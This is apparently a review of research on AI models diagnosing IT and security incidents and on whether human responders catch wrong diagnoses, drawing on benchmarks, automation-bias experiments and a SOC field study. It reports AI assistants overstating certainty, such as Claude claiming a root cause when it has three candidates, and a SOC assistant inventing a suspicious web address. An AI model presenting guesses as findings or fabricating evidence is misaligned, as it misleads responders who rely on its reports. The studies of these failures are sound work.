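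Riddell and colleagues used GPT-5 to label faults in reasoning in about 3,000 investigations. The diagnosis was right at least 15 percentage points less often when the investigation showed any one of four faults: fixing on one hypothesis too early, choosing evidence arbitrarily, going round in circles, or ignoring contrary evidence. The faults may not have caused the errors, since a hard incident could produce both. Still, a responder can look for these faults in an investigation's log without knowing the right answer.

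Alex Palcuie, an engineer at Anthropic who works on keeping its Claude models running, considers **mistaking correlation for causation** the main reason not to trust language models with incidents (*Can Claude Fix Itself?*, 2026). The servers cache intermediate results from each user's prompt so that they don't have to recalculate them for every new word. If they lose the cache, they have to process many prompts again. On Palcuie's graphs, requests then roughly double at the moment errors appear, and later both fall together. Every time he has asked Claude about such a graph, it has diagnosed a rise in demand and recommended more servers, when the lost cache was causing the extra requests.

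This error resembles the imagined surge of shoppers in the checkout incident, but it is harder to catch because the request graph seems to confirm the wrong diagnosis. The responder has to know that a lost cache can look like extra demand. Palcuie has corrected Claude on this six or seven times. He can add the correction to its standing instructions, but he expects it to make the same kind of mistake in other situations. He also thinks a new team member would believe the diagnosis immediately.

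Claude has also found things that Palcuie would have missed. On New Year's Eve, requests to one of Anthropic's models began to fail. Claude traced the errors to a fault in image processing, then found that about 200 accounts had begun, at roughly the same time, to send requests with exactly 22 images. They belonged to a batch of about 4,000 accounts with similar email addresses, most of which had not yet sent anything. Claude diagnosed fraud. Palcuie says he would have recorded a software bug and would not have called the team that deals with account abuse. An assistant's error rate is therefore of little use without the responder's own error rate on the same incidents. Tran, Riddell, Seegers and their colleagues did not measure how engineers would have done with the same evidence.

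### Why correctness is hard to judge

Two engineers from the truck software team rated the diagnoses for Seegers and colleagues, scoring three hypotheses for each of 12 past incidents. They could see the actual repairs, so the conditions for grading were very favourable. At least one engineer accepted one of the three hypotheses in 9 incidents, but both did in only 4. They gave the same hypothesis the same score on a five-point scale less than a third of the time. If only the first hypothesis counted, the more lenient engineer would have accepted 7 of 12 and the stricter one 2.

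The scale helps explain the disagreement. A score of 4, the lowest that counted as correct, meant that the hypothesis identified the defect but explained its effects incompletely or partly wrongly. A score of 3 meant that it identified only the right subsystem or a contributing factor. At the shop, "the database is overloaded" would fall near the line between the two. The statement is true, but whether it is a correct diagnosis depends partly on what someone means to do with it. It might be enough for an engineer who is about to restore the old version anyway, but it would not help the developer who has to find the slow query.

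The researchers also checked, more objectively, whether a hypothesis named a file that the eventual repair changed. The agents' hypotheses did so in 10 of the 12 incidents. But in three incidents where the agents found the right file or module, neither engineer accepted any of the explanations. In another incident, both engineers accepted a hypothesis that identified none of the right places. This mismatch arose because the repair had changed 17 files, and a list of files described it poorly.

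Automatic scoring of the wording is worse. Tran and colleagues compared each diagnosis with the official cause by counting shared words and measuring similarity of meaning. The useless diagnosis of the file upload incident scored well. Official causes often take the form "this happened because of that", and a diagnosis can get much of its score by repeating the first part, which was already in the incident summary.

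Even a correct diagnosis may be luck. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenRCA 2.0* that earlier datasets record only the cause, not how it led to the symptom, so a model can succeed by matching patterns. Their dataset adds the intermediate steps. *DataTrace* describes the result as a large share of correct answers without proper grounding in the evidence. A lucky diagnosis does no harm during that incident, but it inflates the assistant's record and gives a responder more reason to trust the next one.

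The reference answer can also be flawed. The official reports in CloudIR-Bench contain what each company chose to disclose, which may leave out some contributing causes. Palcuie argues that an incident never has a single root cause, because a bad release does damage only if testing and other safeguards also fail. He finds Claude's draft postmortems weak because they settle on one cause.

### Whether stated confidence tracks correctness

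If an assistant's stated confidence is well calibrated, about 80% of the diagnoses it labels 80% certain are correct. A responder could then focus on checking the doubtful ones. None of these studies directly measured calibration for incident diagnosis, but their indirect evidence is discouraging.

Seegers and colleagues had a separate model rate their agents' hypotheses, rather than the agents themselves, because earlier research had found language models' confidence poorly calibrated. A formula then combined these ratings with the number of agents that had reached each hypothesis. Across all 36 hypotheses, the resulting scores had almost no correlation with the engineers' average ratings (0.02).

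That comparison is a little unfair, because the scores are only comparable within a single incident. The ranking did somewhat better within incidents. The more lenient engineer accepted the top hypothesis in 7 of 9 incidents, compared with about 5 expected from a random order. For the stricter engineer, the ranking was no better than random. A responder can reasonably use such a ranking to decide what to check first, but a high score is no reason to skip the check. Hypotheses that several agents had reached also ranked higher, and the correct explanation of the truck on the ramp came third because only one agent had found it.

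A model's tone is also a poor guide to whether its diagnosis is right. Budichenko claims that models in the OpenRCA tests sounded confident whether they were right or wrong, though his slides give no measurement of this. Palcuie has to stop Claude from saying it has found the root cause when it has found three possible ones.

He has had some success asking Claude to flag its uncertainty instead. When Claude drafts a postmortem, his team instructs it to leave a note for a human wherever it is unsure, and nobody treats the document as official until someone has resolved every note. He calls Claude's ability to flag uncertainty imperfect. Reviewers can start with the notes, but they still need to check the other passages because Claude can be wrong without flagging any doubt.

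### From a benchmark to one's own systems

The best model in the study by Riddell and colleagues fell from 31% correct to 3.5% when the researchers moved it from one test system to another. The first result would have been a poor guide to the model's accuracy on the second system. Averaging over several systems doesn't solve the problem. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, examined three families of benchmarks covering 11 subsystems. These benchmarks commonly rank methods by a single combined score. Engineers then read the ranking as a recommendation for their own system, where a different method may be best.

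Benchmarks also leave out much of what makes real incidents difficult. Riddell and colleagues gave the models alerts from one fault at a time, with the anomalies already picked out of the telemetry. In a live service, two faults can overlap and most of the data is irrelevant. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn't Root Cause Analysis* argues more broadly that benchmark scores do not show whether a tool is ready for production. Traversal has a commercial interest in this argument, but the point about overlapping faults does not depend on it.

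Other differences raise or lower scores in ways that are hard to predict. Models may have been trained on public incident reports, which Tran and colleagues could not rule out. A company's own assistant may do better with good runbooks and a record of recent releases, or worse with patchy logs. According to Microsoft's *OpenRCA* page, people who submit results measure accuracy in their own environment, so even two scores on that benchmark may reflect different setups.

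Running the assistant on a company's own past incidents gives a more useful figure, provided that it can't see how they ended. Seegers and colleagues restored the code to its state just before each repair and hid everything that came later, including the developers' discussions. But they used only 12 incidents, chosen for variety. Even with a random sample, nine successes out of 12 would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 43% to 95%. With 75 successes out of 100, the range would narrow to roughly 65% to 83%. Many teams won't have 100 well-documented incidents, and any team would have to repeat the test for each new version of the model.

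## Laboratory tests of whether operators catch a wrong diagnosis

Laboratory experiments can measure how often people catch an aid's wrong diagnosis. The experimenter chooses the fault, makes the aid name a different one, and logs every reading a participant opens before deciding. A company can't work out how many errors its responders catch from its assistant's error rate alone.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, ran two such experiments with engineering students in Berlin, using the same simulated spacecraft as Reichenbach and colleagues' 2010 study. The aid was a conventional program with no language model, but the students were in much the same position as a responder under the co-pilot model.

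### The task and the warning

The simulated system keeps the air in a space capsule breathable by automatically holding oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within their limits. Nine kinds of fault can disrupt it, such as a leaking valve or a broken sensor. When one occurs, a warning light turns red and a clock starts, and the student has to identify the fault and order the matching repair. The repair takes a minute, during which she keeps the affected part of the system within its limits by hand. If she ordered the wrong repair, the light stays red and she has to try again, so she learns of a mistake quickly.

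She also has two side tasks that divide her attention. She has to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears at unpredictable times, about twice a minute.

As in the 2010 study, the operator has to click on a tank level, flow rate or history graph to see it, and it disappears after ten seconds. For most faults, two to four of these readings are enough to confirm or refute a diagnosis. For the hardest faults, the readings leave two possibilities open, and she can tell them apart only by changing something in the system and watching the effect. The researchers listed the necessary checks for every fault in advance.

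The first experiment had 56 students in four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid. The second had an aid that gave only a diagnosis, the third had one that also listed recommended actions, and the fourth had one that carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed the diagnosis. All the students learned the system in a four-and-a-half-hour session and passed a test on it. Those with an aid then practised using it. The aid was right every time during practice, but the researchers told the students that it was not perfectly reliable and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

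On the second day, they worked through five 40-minute blocks. Everyone worked unaided in the first and last blocks. In the three blocks between, the aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults in a row, then displayed the wrong diagnosis for one more fault at the end of the fourth block.

### Eighteen wrong repairs

Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis and 24 (57%) caught it. With so few students, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 72%. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. The fault was evidently not very hard, and the students with an aid would probably have done better without it.

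The aid had helped until then. Before they had it, the three groups diagnosed between 81% and 86% of faults correctly at the first attempt. With it, they got almost all of them right, worked faster and found the work less demanding. The unaided group averaged 91% in the blocks where the others had the aid, while the aided students averaged about 98%, even counting the failure.

These numbers give a rough estimate of how often such an aid can be wrong before it causes more mistakes than it prevents. If people accept all its correct diagnoses and 43% of its wrong ones, and would get 9% of faults wrong without it, the limit is about one time in five. Language models were wrong more often than that in most of the tests on incident diagnosis. The real limit could be higher, because people would surely check more carefully if the aid failed so often, or lower, because the estimate assumes that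 everyone who rejects a wrong diagnosis finds the right one.

More automation did not produce more commission errors. Six students followed the wrong diagnosis when the aid only diagnosed, seven when it also recommended actions, and five when it carried them out. Differences that small could easily be due to chance. Students with the most automated aid did accept its diagnoses faster, after 21 seconds on average compared with 28 in the other two groups, although all three aids supplied the same diagnosis. In the last block, which had no aid, these students diagnosed faults as well as the others, but unlike the others, they had not improved at controlling the system by hand.

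The students also skipped more checks when checking took more work. Averaged over all three aided groups, they carried out 97.6% of the necessary checks when two readings were enough, 93.1% when they needed three or four, and 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system. For these hardest faults, most students with the most automated aid still opened the readings but tended to leave out the interventions. In the slow checkout, the comparable check was putting the old version back on one server to see whether that server recovered, and an engineer in a hurry might well only look at the graphs instead.

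Eleven of the 18 students who made errors had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. The other seven had stopped checking.

Judging by the timing of their clicks, students who caught the error spent noticeably longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, as people would if they had just seen something that didn't fit. Those who missed it went through the readings at their usual pace. They would probably have slowed down too if they had noticed the contradiction and decided to trust the aid anyway. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students still checked the readings out of routine but no longer took in what was on the screen.

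### Asking people what they had just seen

To test this suspicion, the researchers ran a second experiment with 88 other students, all of whom used the most automated aid. The experiment ended with a wrong diagnosis from the aid, and the simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected it. The students then answered questions about which diagnosis the aid had proposed, which readings they had opened and how the critical ones related to each other. The log recorded what they had looked at, and their answers showed how much of it they had taken in.

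Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis, for different reasons:

- Six had checked incompletely. They had not opened all the readings they needed.
- Four had looked without taking in. They had opened everything but could not correctly report what they had seen.
- One had discounted the evidence. He reported the contradictory readings correctly, had followed the aid regardless, and could not give a clear reason.

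Three of the four students who had looked at the readings without taking them in reported that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right. It was actually much lower. Of the 77 students who caught the error, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

A recall test can't separate these cases perfectly. A student might have noticed the low flow, discounted it in favor of the aid's answer, and moments later misremembered it as a reading that fitted that answer. The sample is also tiny, but the second experiment's results are consistent with the timing in the first. Of the 29 people who followed a wrong diagnosis in the two experiments, 16 had opened every necessary reading, so an audit of their clicks would have found nothing missing.

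### What people learn from seeing the aid fail

The second experiment also tested whether students became more careful after seeing the aid make a mistake. Half of them saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, while the other half had only the general warning. Within each half, some students then saw five correct diagnoses before the critical one and others saw 20. The table shows how many students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end.

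| Earlier experience | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Warning and one wrong diagnosis | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 20.4% of those who had only been told that the aid could fail followed it, compared with 4.5% of those who had seen it fail. A longer run of correct diagnoses made no significant difference, which is a little surprising because people might grow careless as the successes accumulate. Two hours in a laboratory may be too short for that to happen.

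The researchers followed two of the groups over the full two hours. Students who had seen a failure carried out 97.4% of the necessary checks on later, correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for students who had not seen one. The more careful students did not take significantly longer. Their trust in the aid, rated on a ten-point scale, fell sharply after the failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking stayed thorough. A survey of how much responders trust an assistant could therefore be a poor measure of how carefully they check it.

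What operators learn from one kind of failure may not carry over to another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 23 students on an earlier version of the simulation. During practice, about half saw the aid miss two of ten faults, giving no alarm. The others were only told that failures could happen. In the test, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

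Experience helped a great deal with missed alarms. When the aid gave no alarm for the tenth fault, 80% of the students who had only been warned that this could happen failed to notice the problem in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen it happen in practice. By the thirteenth fault the first group had caught up, with only 22% missing it. Apparently, they had started watching the system for themselves after a single missed alarm.

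Yet when the aid misdiagnosed the next fault, 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, and the two groups did about equally badly. Most of them had just noticed the aid miss a fault, but this had not made them suspicious of its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues see something positive in this, because distrusting one function of a machine without distrusting all of them takes fairly fine judgment. The result is a concern for incident response, though, because an engineer who has learned that her assistant overlooks problems may still trust the causes it names.

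These students also checked less than those in the 2012 experiments. On the first nine faults, they opened an average of 60% of the readings relevant to the aid's diagnosis. Those who later made the commission error had opened 49%, compared with 89% for those who avoided it. About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings they needed to check it.

Manzey and colleagues put the error rate in this study at 75% and contrast it with 21% in another study from the same year, by Bahner, Hueper and Manzey. In the latter, students who had seen wrong diagnoses during training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned. It isn't clear why the rates differ so much. The groups were small, and the training and faults varied, but the simulation and the type of participant were essentially the same. The catch rate on this one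 task ranged from about 25% to over 95%, so no single figure from these experiments is reliable enough to use in a risk assessment.

### Tired operators, and an aid that stops working

Responders often work at night. In another Berlin experiment with the simulated spacecraft, students working at night made fewer commission errors than those working by day, despite their fatigue. Each of the 32 students worked one session during the day and one between 4 and 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The aid gave its only wrong diagnosis in the second session, which fell at night for half of them. Seven of the 16 students who received it during the day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who received it at night.

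The tired students checked more, carrying out 97% of the necessary checks at night compared with 92% by day, and they spent three seconds longer on them. They seem to have known they were impaired and compensated for it, which slowed their reactions on a side task. Students with the more automated aid also had more trouble at night when they had to manage without it. It is uncertain how far this applies to on-call engineers. Someone who has stayed up all night for an experiment knows she is tired and has had time to adjust, but an engineer woken by her phone at 3 a.m. may have been awake for only a few minutes.

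An aid can also fail by giving no answer. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared this kind of failure with wrong advice. Their participants controlled a simulated environmental process and came to depend on an aid that worked perfectly for several trials. Then, without warning, the aid either disappeared or gave wrong advice. People who lost the aid took longer and became somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

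This is a good argument for letting an assistant decline to name a cause, which the models in CloudIR-Bench rarely did. An engineer who receives no diagnosis loses some time but knows that she has to investigate. Wickens and colleagues recommend that an aid at least indicate when its confidence is low, which requires a confidence estimate that reflects how likely the aid is to be right.

### A second person and a reminder to check

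Many organisations would respond to these results by adding another reviewer or an on-screen instruction to verify. Skitka tested both in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

The participants were undergraduates performing a simplified version of a pilot's work. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map. An automated aid told them when a gauge or the map required a response and what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could check the aid at a glance.

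In a preliminary experiment with 80 students, the aid failed to announce six out of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without an aid. Those with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them obeyed all six. As in Berlin, students with the aid still did better overall, with 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 for those without.

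Skitka's students did not think the aid was infallible. On average they guessed that it gave correct instructions 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Feedback may partly explain why repeated failures didn't make them more careful, when a single failure had a strong effect in Berlin. A student in the Berlin experiment who ordered the wrong repair on the spacecraft saw the warning light stay red. Skitka mentions performance feedback only for the practice flights, so her students may have obeyed wrong instructions without ever finding out.

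The main experiment had 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one person handled the controls. The other helped watch the gauges and map, and did multiplication problems in between to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. Each crew also received one of three kinds of training. Some learned that they could check the aid's instructions, and others learned that they had to. A third group also had to check, and learned about omission and commission errors, why people tend to make them, and how to avoid them.

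The second person made no difference, and neither did the word "Verify" or the training that made checking compulsory. Across all conditions, crews followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong instructions and missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events.

Only the explanation of the errors had a measurable effect. Crews that had heard it obeyed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those told only that they could check and 3.31 for those told they had to. Compared with telling crews only that they could check, the explanation raised the catch rate from 36% to 57%. This is a worthwhile gain for a few minutes' instruction, but crews still obeyed more than two in five wrong instructions. The explanation did not reduce omission errors.

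Skitka had thought a second person might help, by doubling the chance that somebody notices an error, or might do harm, because people often make less effort when they share a task. Her experiment can't show whether these effects cancelled out or neither occurred. The second person was also busy with sums, so the setup fairly resembles a colleague approving a change while working on her own ticket. A second person with nothing else to do might catch more errors.

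It is less surprising that the reminder failed, since it appeared beside every instruction, right or wrong, and so gave operators no information about which ones to doubt. A banner telling responders that AI can make mistakes has the same problem.

### Tests with current AI

Experiments with current AI are closer to incident response in subject matter, but they reveal less about catch rates.

Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, gave security tasks to 21 master's students with a security background. Eleven worked unaided, and ten could use any language model. The tasks resembled those in a professional certification exam and included recognising fraudulent emails, ranking passwords, interpreting suspicious logins and choosing a response to an incident. The students with a model mostly did better. In the email task, the largest gap was on a harmless message, which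 88% of the students with a model recognised as harmless, compared with 18% of those without one.

They did worse on some of the hard questions. When matching defences with threats, they often chose redundancy (spare copies of systems) against intruders who stay hidden for a long time and against previously unknown software flaws, though it offers little protection from either. Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) describes such results as cases of people following a model's incorrect suggestions.

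That may be what happened, but the study can't establish it. The researchers planted no wrong output, and they report the students' answers but not the models' suggestions. A student might have misread good advice, or might not have asked a model at all, since some participants chose to answer the more demanding questions without one. Pekaric and colleagues say future studies should include a condition in which a model answers alone, which would show how often its advice is wrong.

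The paper also reports that resilient students, who agreed with statements about recovering quickly from stress, benefited much more from the models. The correlation between resilience and accuracy was 0.86 in the group with models. But that group had only ten people, and their resilience scores varied little, with a standard deviation below one point on a scale from 6 to 30, so the result is not a sound basis for choosing responders.

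In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) planted errors. Participants triaged security alerts in a simulated security operations centre, with an AI tool that recommended a priority and gave a short explanation. Some alerts were clearly harmless, some clearly malicious, and others borderline or deliberately misleading. The participants were used to technical systems and alerts, but not all were professional analysts.

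Some people accepted more and more of the tool's recommendations as the session went on, decided faster, and described their choices as obvious. Others became sceptical after a misleading recommendation early in the session. They kept checking by hand and often overrode the tool even when it had become more accurate. If the early error caused their scepticism, seeing an assistant fail can have a drawback that did not appear in Berlin, because people who override correct recommendations lose much of the assistant's benefit.

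Participants also accepted assertively worded recommendations more readily than hedged ones, and some mentioned the tool's tone when explaining why they had agreed. The drift towards automatic acceptance was faster when the recommendations were consistently confident. This is troubling because language models tend to present their diagnoses confidently.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Malamas and Koutras don't state how many people took part or how often they followed the misleading recommendations, so nobody can calculate a catch rate. They also compare people who met an early error with people who didn't, even though everyone saw the same alerts in the same order. Perhaps the two groups were actually those who noticed the early error and those who missed it. If so, the sceptics may have been more careful from the start, rather than becoming careful because of the early error.

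The largest of these tests comes from medicine. In a 2025 study by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses monitored patients remotely and judged how likely each was to need urgent care. AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care*, a summary from an association of nurse leaders, reports that accurate AI predictions improved the participants' performance by 50% to 60%, while inaccurate ones made it fall sharply. The researchers may have planted the inaccurate predictions or taken them from an algorithm's ordinary mistakes.

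In Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, Morey concludes that a safety-critical system has to be tested with its users. He argues that no algorithm will ever be perfect, so the people and the AI together have to be able to cope when the AI performs badly. An accuracy score for the algorithm alone doesn't measure whether they can. Only 12 of the study's 462 participants were qualified nurses, so it provides little evidence about whether professional experience protects people from the AI's errors.

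### From students and older aids to responders

None of these experiments tested working incident responders on a wrong diagnosis written by a language model, so anyone using the results has to judge how much the differences matter. Some could make responders more likely to catch an error than the participants were, and others less likely.

Professional experience probably helps less than one would hope. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots dealt with ice on a simulated aircraft. An aid indicated whether the ice was on the wings or the tail, and for some pilots it also recommended what to do. The pilots made many more correct decisions with the aid than without it when it was right, but did worse than with no aid when it was wrong, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The aid that recommended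 actions did more harm than the one that only located the ice, a difference that did not appear among the Berlin students. Skitka mentions a parallel study in which two-person pilot crews still made the same kind of errors, though it had no solo pilots for comparison.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed earlier experiments and similarly concluded that both novices and experts fail to monitor automation properly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not fix this. The Berlin students were not really novices at their task, since they had trained for hours, passed a test, and found the critical fault 93% of the time without the aid. An engineer in her first month on call may know her company's systems less well than the students knew the spacecraft.

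The aid's diagnoses were easier to check than diagnoses in most incidents. The students knew all nine possible faults, and a few readings were enough to prove the aid wrong. An engineer facing a real incident has no complete list of causes, and her telemetry may fit several of them. This difference probably makes the experiments overestimate how many errors responders catch.

The Berlin aid was right 18 or 20 times in a row, while a language model assistant may be wrong half the time on hard incidents. Responders who see that many errors will probably behave more like the students who had already seen a wrong diagnosis. However, *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring people's tendency to monitor machines too little, cites an experiment in which participants detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people working manually.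 An assistant can also be right on routine alerts for weeks and then fail on an unusual one, which leaves the engineer in much the same position as the Berlin students who had seen only correct diagnoses.

The answers also differ in form. The spacecraft's aid displayed the name of a fault and perhaps a list of actions, while a language model writes an explanation. An explanation may persuade people who would have questioned a bare label, but it also gives them specific claims to test, which takes less effort if the report links each claim to a query. None of these experiments compared a bare label with a written explanation of the same wrong diagnosis, so it is still unclear which effect is stronger.

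The students had little to lose, since the astronauts were simulated and nobody's job was at risk. Responders have more reason to be careful but also more reason to hurry, and only studies of live work can show how they balance the two. Responders also use the same assistant for months or years, whereas trust had only a few hours to develop in the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, who acknowledge that they can't tell how this affected the results.

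Of these findings, a company would most like to reproduce the benefit of having seen the aid fail, but that benefit depends on people discovering the failures. On-call engineers usually do, but an analyst who closes a real attack as a false alarm gets no signal like the spacecraft's red light that she was wrong. She could accept dozens of an assistant's errors over a year and still be like a student who was only warned that the aid could fail, unless someone deliberately shows her wrong diagnoses, for example in a drill.

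## What responders do with AI output in live work

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of responders using an AI assistant on real alerts. Over fourteen months, two doctoral students worked as tier 1 analysts in a large university's SOC and built an assistant for the job, called the companion. Other analysts also used it in the last four months, and the researchers compared its drafts with what the analysts filed.

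The students had noticed that analysts spent only a small part of their time on each alert making judgements. They spent much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to the next and waiting. For a typical alert, an analyst looks up an outside internet address with services that rate addresses as safe or dangerous, searches the logs for the university machine that contacted it, and checks two internal systems to find out whose machine it is.

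The companion does these lookups and drafts a report in the SOC's own format, ending with a verdict and a recommended action. It uses a fairly small language model running inside the SOC, and its tools are read-only. The analyst can question the draft, supply missing facts or rerun the investigation with different instructions. She closes the ticket herself and is responsible for the decision.

The researchers offered the companion only to analysts whom the SOC's managers considered experienced, to make missed errors less likely. All had worked there for at least six months. Use was voluntary, and the researchers told the analysts to treat its output as decision support, not as authoritative. Between 29 April and 31 July 2026, six analysts used it on 108 tickets. Three of them account for 100 of those tickets, so the results mostly reflect how those three worked.

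### What the analysts kept

Two researchers compared every draft with the closing report. They used the first 30 tickets to settle their definitions, then coded the other 78 separately and agreed on over 99% of their decisions. The analysts reused the draft's text in 98 tickets (91%), word for word in 35 and partly in 63. The analysts kept the draft's verdict in 72 tickets (67%) and its recommendation in 74 (69%).

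The verdict was always benign (harmless), uncertain or malicious. The counts that Banstola and colleagues report are enough to work out how each group of drafts ended:

| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious | Recommended action deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 | 10 |

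The 69% makes the companion's recommendations look better than they were, because it includes benign drafts, which propose no action for analysts to delete. The analysts deleted the recommended action from 34 of the other 70 drafts. In two of those 34 cases, someone had already carried out the action.

Analysts who deleted an action usually left the rest of the draft alone. The researchers used a program to score how closely the wording of each analyst's report matched the draft. The median score was 96.7% across all tickets and 94.2% among those with a deleted action. A report that an analyst writes from scratch scores about 50%, because it shares addresses and machine names with the draft.

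The analysts accepted drafts selectively, and those who kept the findings but cut the last few sentences had presumably read what they cut. There is also some direct evidence of checking. In 51 tickets, the closing report contained at least one image that the companion had not captured, which suggests that the analyst had opened a source herself. Analysts may have done so in other tickets without saving an image.

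None of this gives a catch rate, because nobody worked the same tickets independently to establish how many drafts were wrong. The analysts could read the companion's reasoning before they decided, and it may have persuaded them to keep wrong verdicts. Some of the verdicts they changed may have been right. They also chose which alerts to give the companion, and may have handled the unusual ones themselves.

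The analysts changed 36 verdicts, 34 of them to something milder, and left all 38 benign verdicts unchanged. Most alerts are harmless, so all 38 may have been correct. But that row of the table would look the same if the analysts had never checked the benign drafts, and a real attack labelled benign is the error a SOC most needs them to catch.

### Seven disagreements and 26 deleted doubts

In seven tickets the two verdicts directly conflicted. Each time, the companion's was malicious and the analyst's was benign.

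Banstola and colleagues consider only one of these a clear error by the companion. A Windows computer had contacted a public website that shows visitors their own internet address. The site is harmless, but programs that steal data from infected machines use such sites to report where their victim is, so the contact set off an alert. The alert linked to a page about one of these programs as background. The companion's draft treated that program as though it had turned up on the university's computer, but also noted that a search of the computer's activity had found no match. A careful reader could catch this contradiction from the draft alone.

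The other six were matters of judgement, and five depended on how much weight to give an address's clean reputation when its traffic looked suspicious. In four of those five, the firewall had blocked incoming traffic that resembled the messages attackers use to control infected machines. The traffic came from servers at large cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, and no reputation service had flagged them. The analysts closed the tickets as benign because the traffic never got in. The two verdicts may not conflict, since the sender could have been malicious without the university needing to do anything. The clean reputation is weak evidence either way, because anyone can rent a server from those companies.

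A manager who counted overrides would credit the analysts with seven catches, but the evidence supports only one.

In another 26 tickets, the companion's draft expressed uncertainty, and the analyst deleted it and closed the ticket as benign. Fifteen of these tickets were about Cloudflare tunnels. A tunnel gives a computer inside a private network a public web address, so people outside can reach it. Students set them up for their own projects, and attackers use them to control machines they have broken into.

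The analysts trusted their own knowledge over the machine's output, so automation bias can't explain these deletions. Banstola and colleagues point out that tunnels are ordinary on a network where students run their own devices, which the companion had no way to look up. That is a sensible reason to close most of the tickets, but it doesn't help anyone find the harmful exception, and an intruder's tunnel on a student's laptop might look much like the student's own. The sample alert in the study includes a request for the university to confirm that the traffic is authorised, which somebody could do by asking the laptop's owner. The researchers don't report how often anyone did this.

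Deleting the stated doubt from a ticket can also mislead people who read it later. If the tunnel turns out to have been an intruder's, the next investigator will find a firm verdict and no sign that the evidence was inconclusive.

One draft named a suspicious web address that the model had invented. The address appeared in neither the alert nor any tool's results. It had the usual form of a tunnel address, and nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding. The analyst caught the error by asking where the address had come from. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that the analysts stayed vigilant.

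This case is better evidence than the overrides because the companion's logs keep every tool result, so the researchers could check all 108 tickets for invented evidence. They recorded no other case. But this is only one error, and the logs would not reveal a wrong conclusion drawn from genuine results. The analysts rarely questioned the companion like this. They sent it a further message in only 17 tickets, and asked for raw evidence in six.

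### Screenshots and saved time

At first, the companion reported each service's results as text. The text was correct, but the analysts would not accept it, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The researchers then changed the software so that for every lookup a tool made, a hidden browser opened the corresponding page and took a screenshot. The companion's language model handles only text, so it can't generate a fake one. The analysts had always put screenshots in their own reports.

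The first ticket with screenshots dates from 28 May. Median reuse was 50.0% over the three tickets before the change and 96.7% over the 105 after it, but three tickets are too few for a reliable baseline. Judging by the scores, the analysts wrote two of those three reports largely from scratch and kept almost all of the AI's text in the third.

The analysts also grew used to the companion, and some wrote their own instructions for it. Median reuse was 98.2% in the 55 tickets that used an analyst's own instructions and 69.8% in the 38 that used the original ones. In July the researchers added a second standard set of instructions that changed only the report's layout, and median reuse in the 15 tickets that used it was 94.2%. Differences between analysts and weeks may explain some of that gap, but reuse probably depends a good deal on whether a draft looks like something the analyst would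 have written.

The growth in use is a stronger sign that the pictures mattered. The analysts barely used the companion in the first four weeks, but in the last four they used it on almost half of the SOC's tickets. One of them had said that they would need to see how it reached its conclusion to trust it more. A picture of the source lets the analyst quickly check that the page contains what the draft reports, but it doesn't help with checking the inference from the page to the verdict. In the four firewall disagreements, the analyst and the companion had the same facts and drew different conclusions. The companion also selects which pages to open.

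Banstola and colleagues estimate that the companion saved its three main users 30% to 50% of their time on each ticket. They had no timings of tickets that analysts worked by hand. Instead, they asked the analysts before the deployment how long a ticket usually took them, and afterwards how much time the companion saved:

| Analyst | Own estimate by hand | Measured median with companion | Own estimate of the saving |
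|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 10 to 20 minutes | 9.9 minutes | Half |
| A3 | About 15 minutes, up to an hour if unfamiliar | 7.6 minutes | About 40% |
| A5 | 8 minutes if routine, 20 to 30 if complex | 20.6 minutes | 10 minutes |

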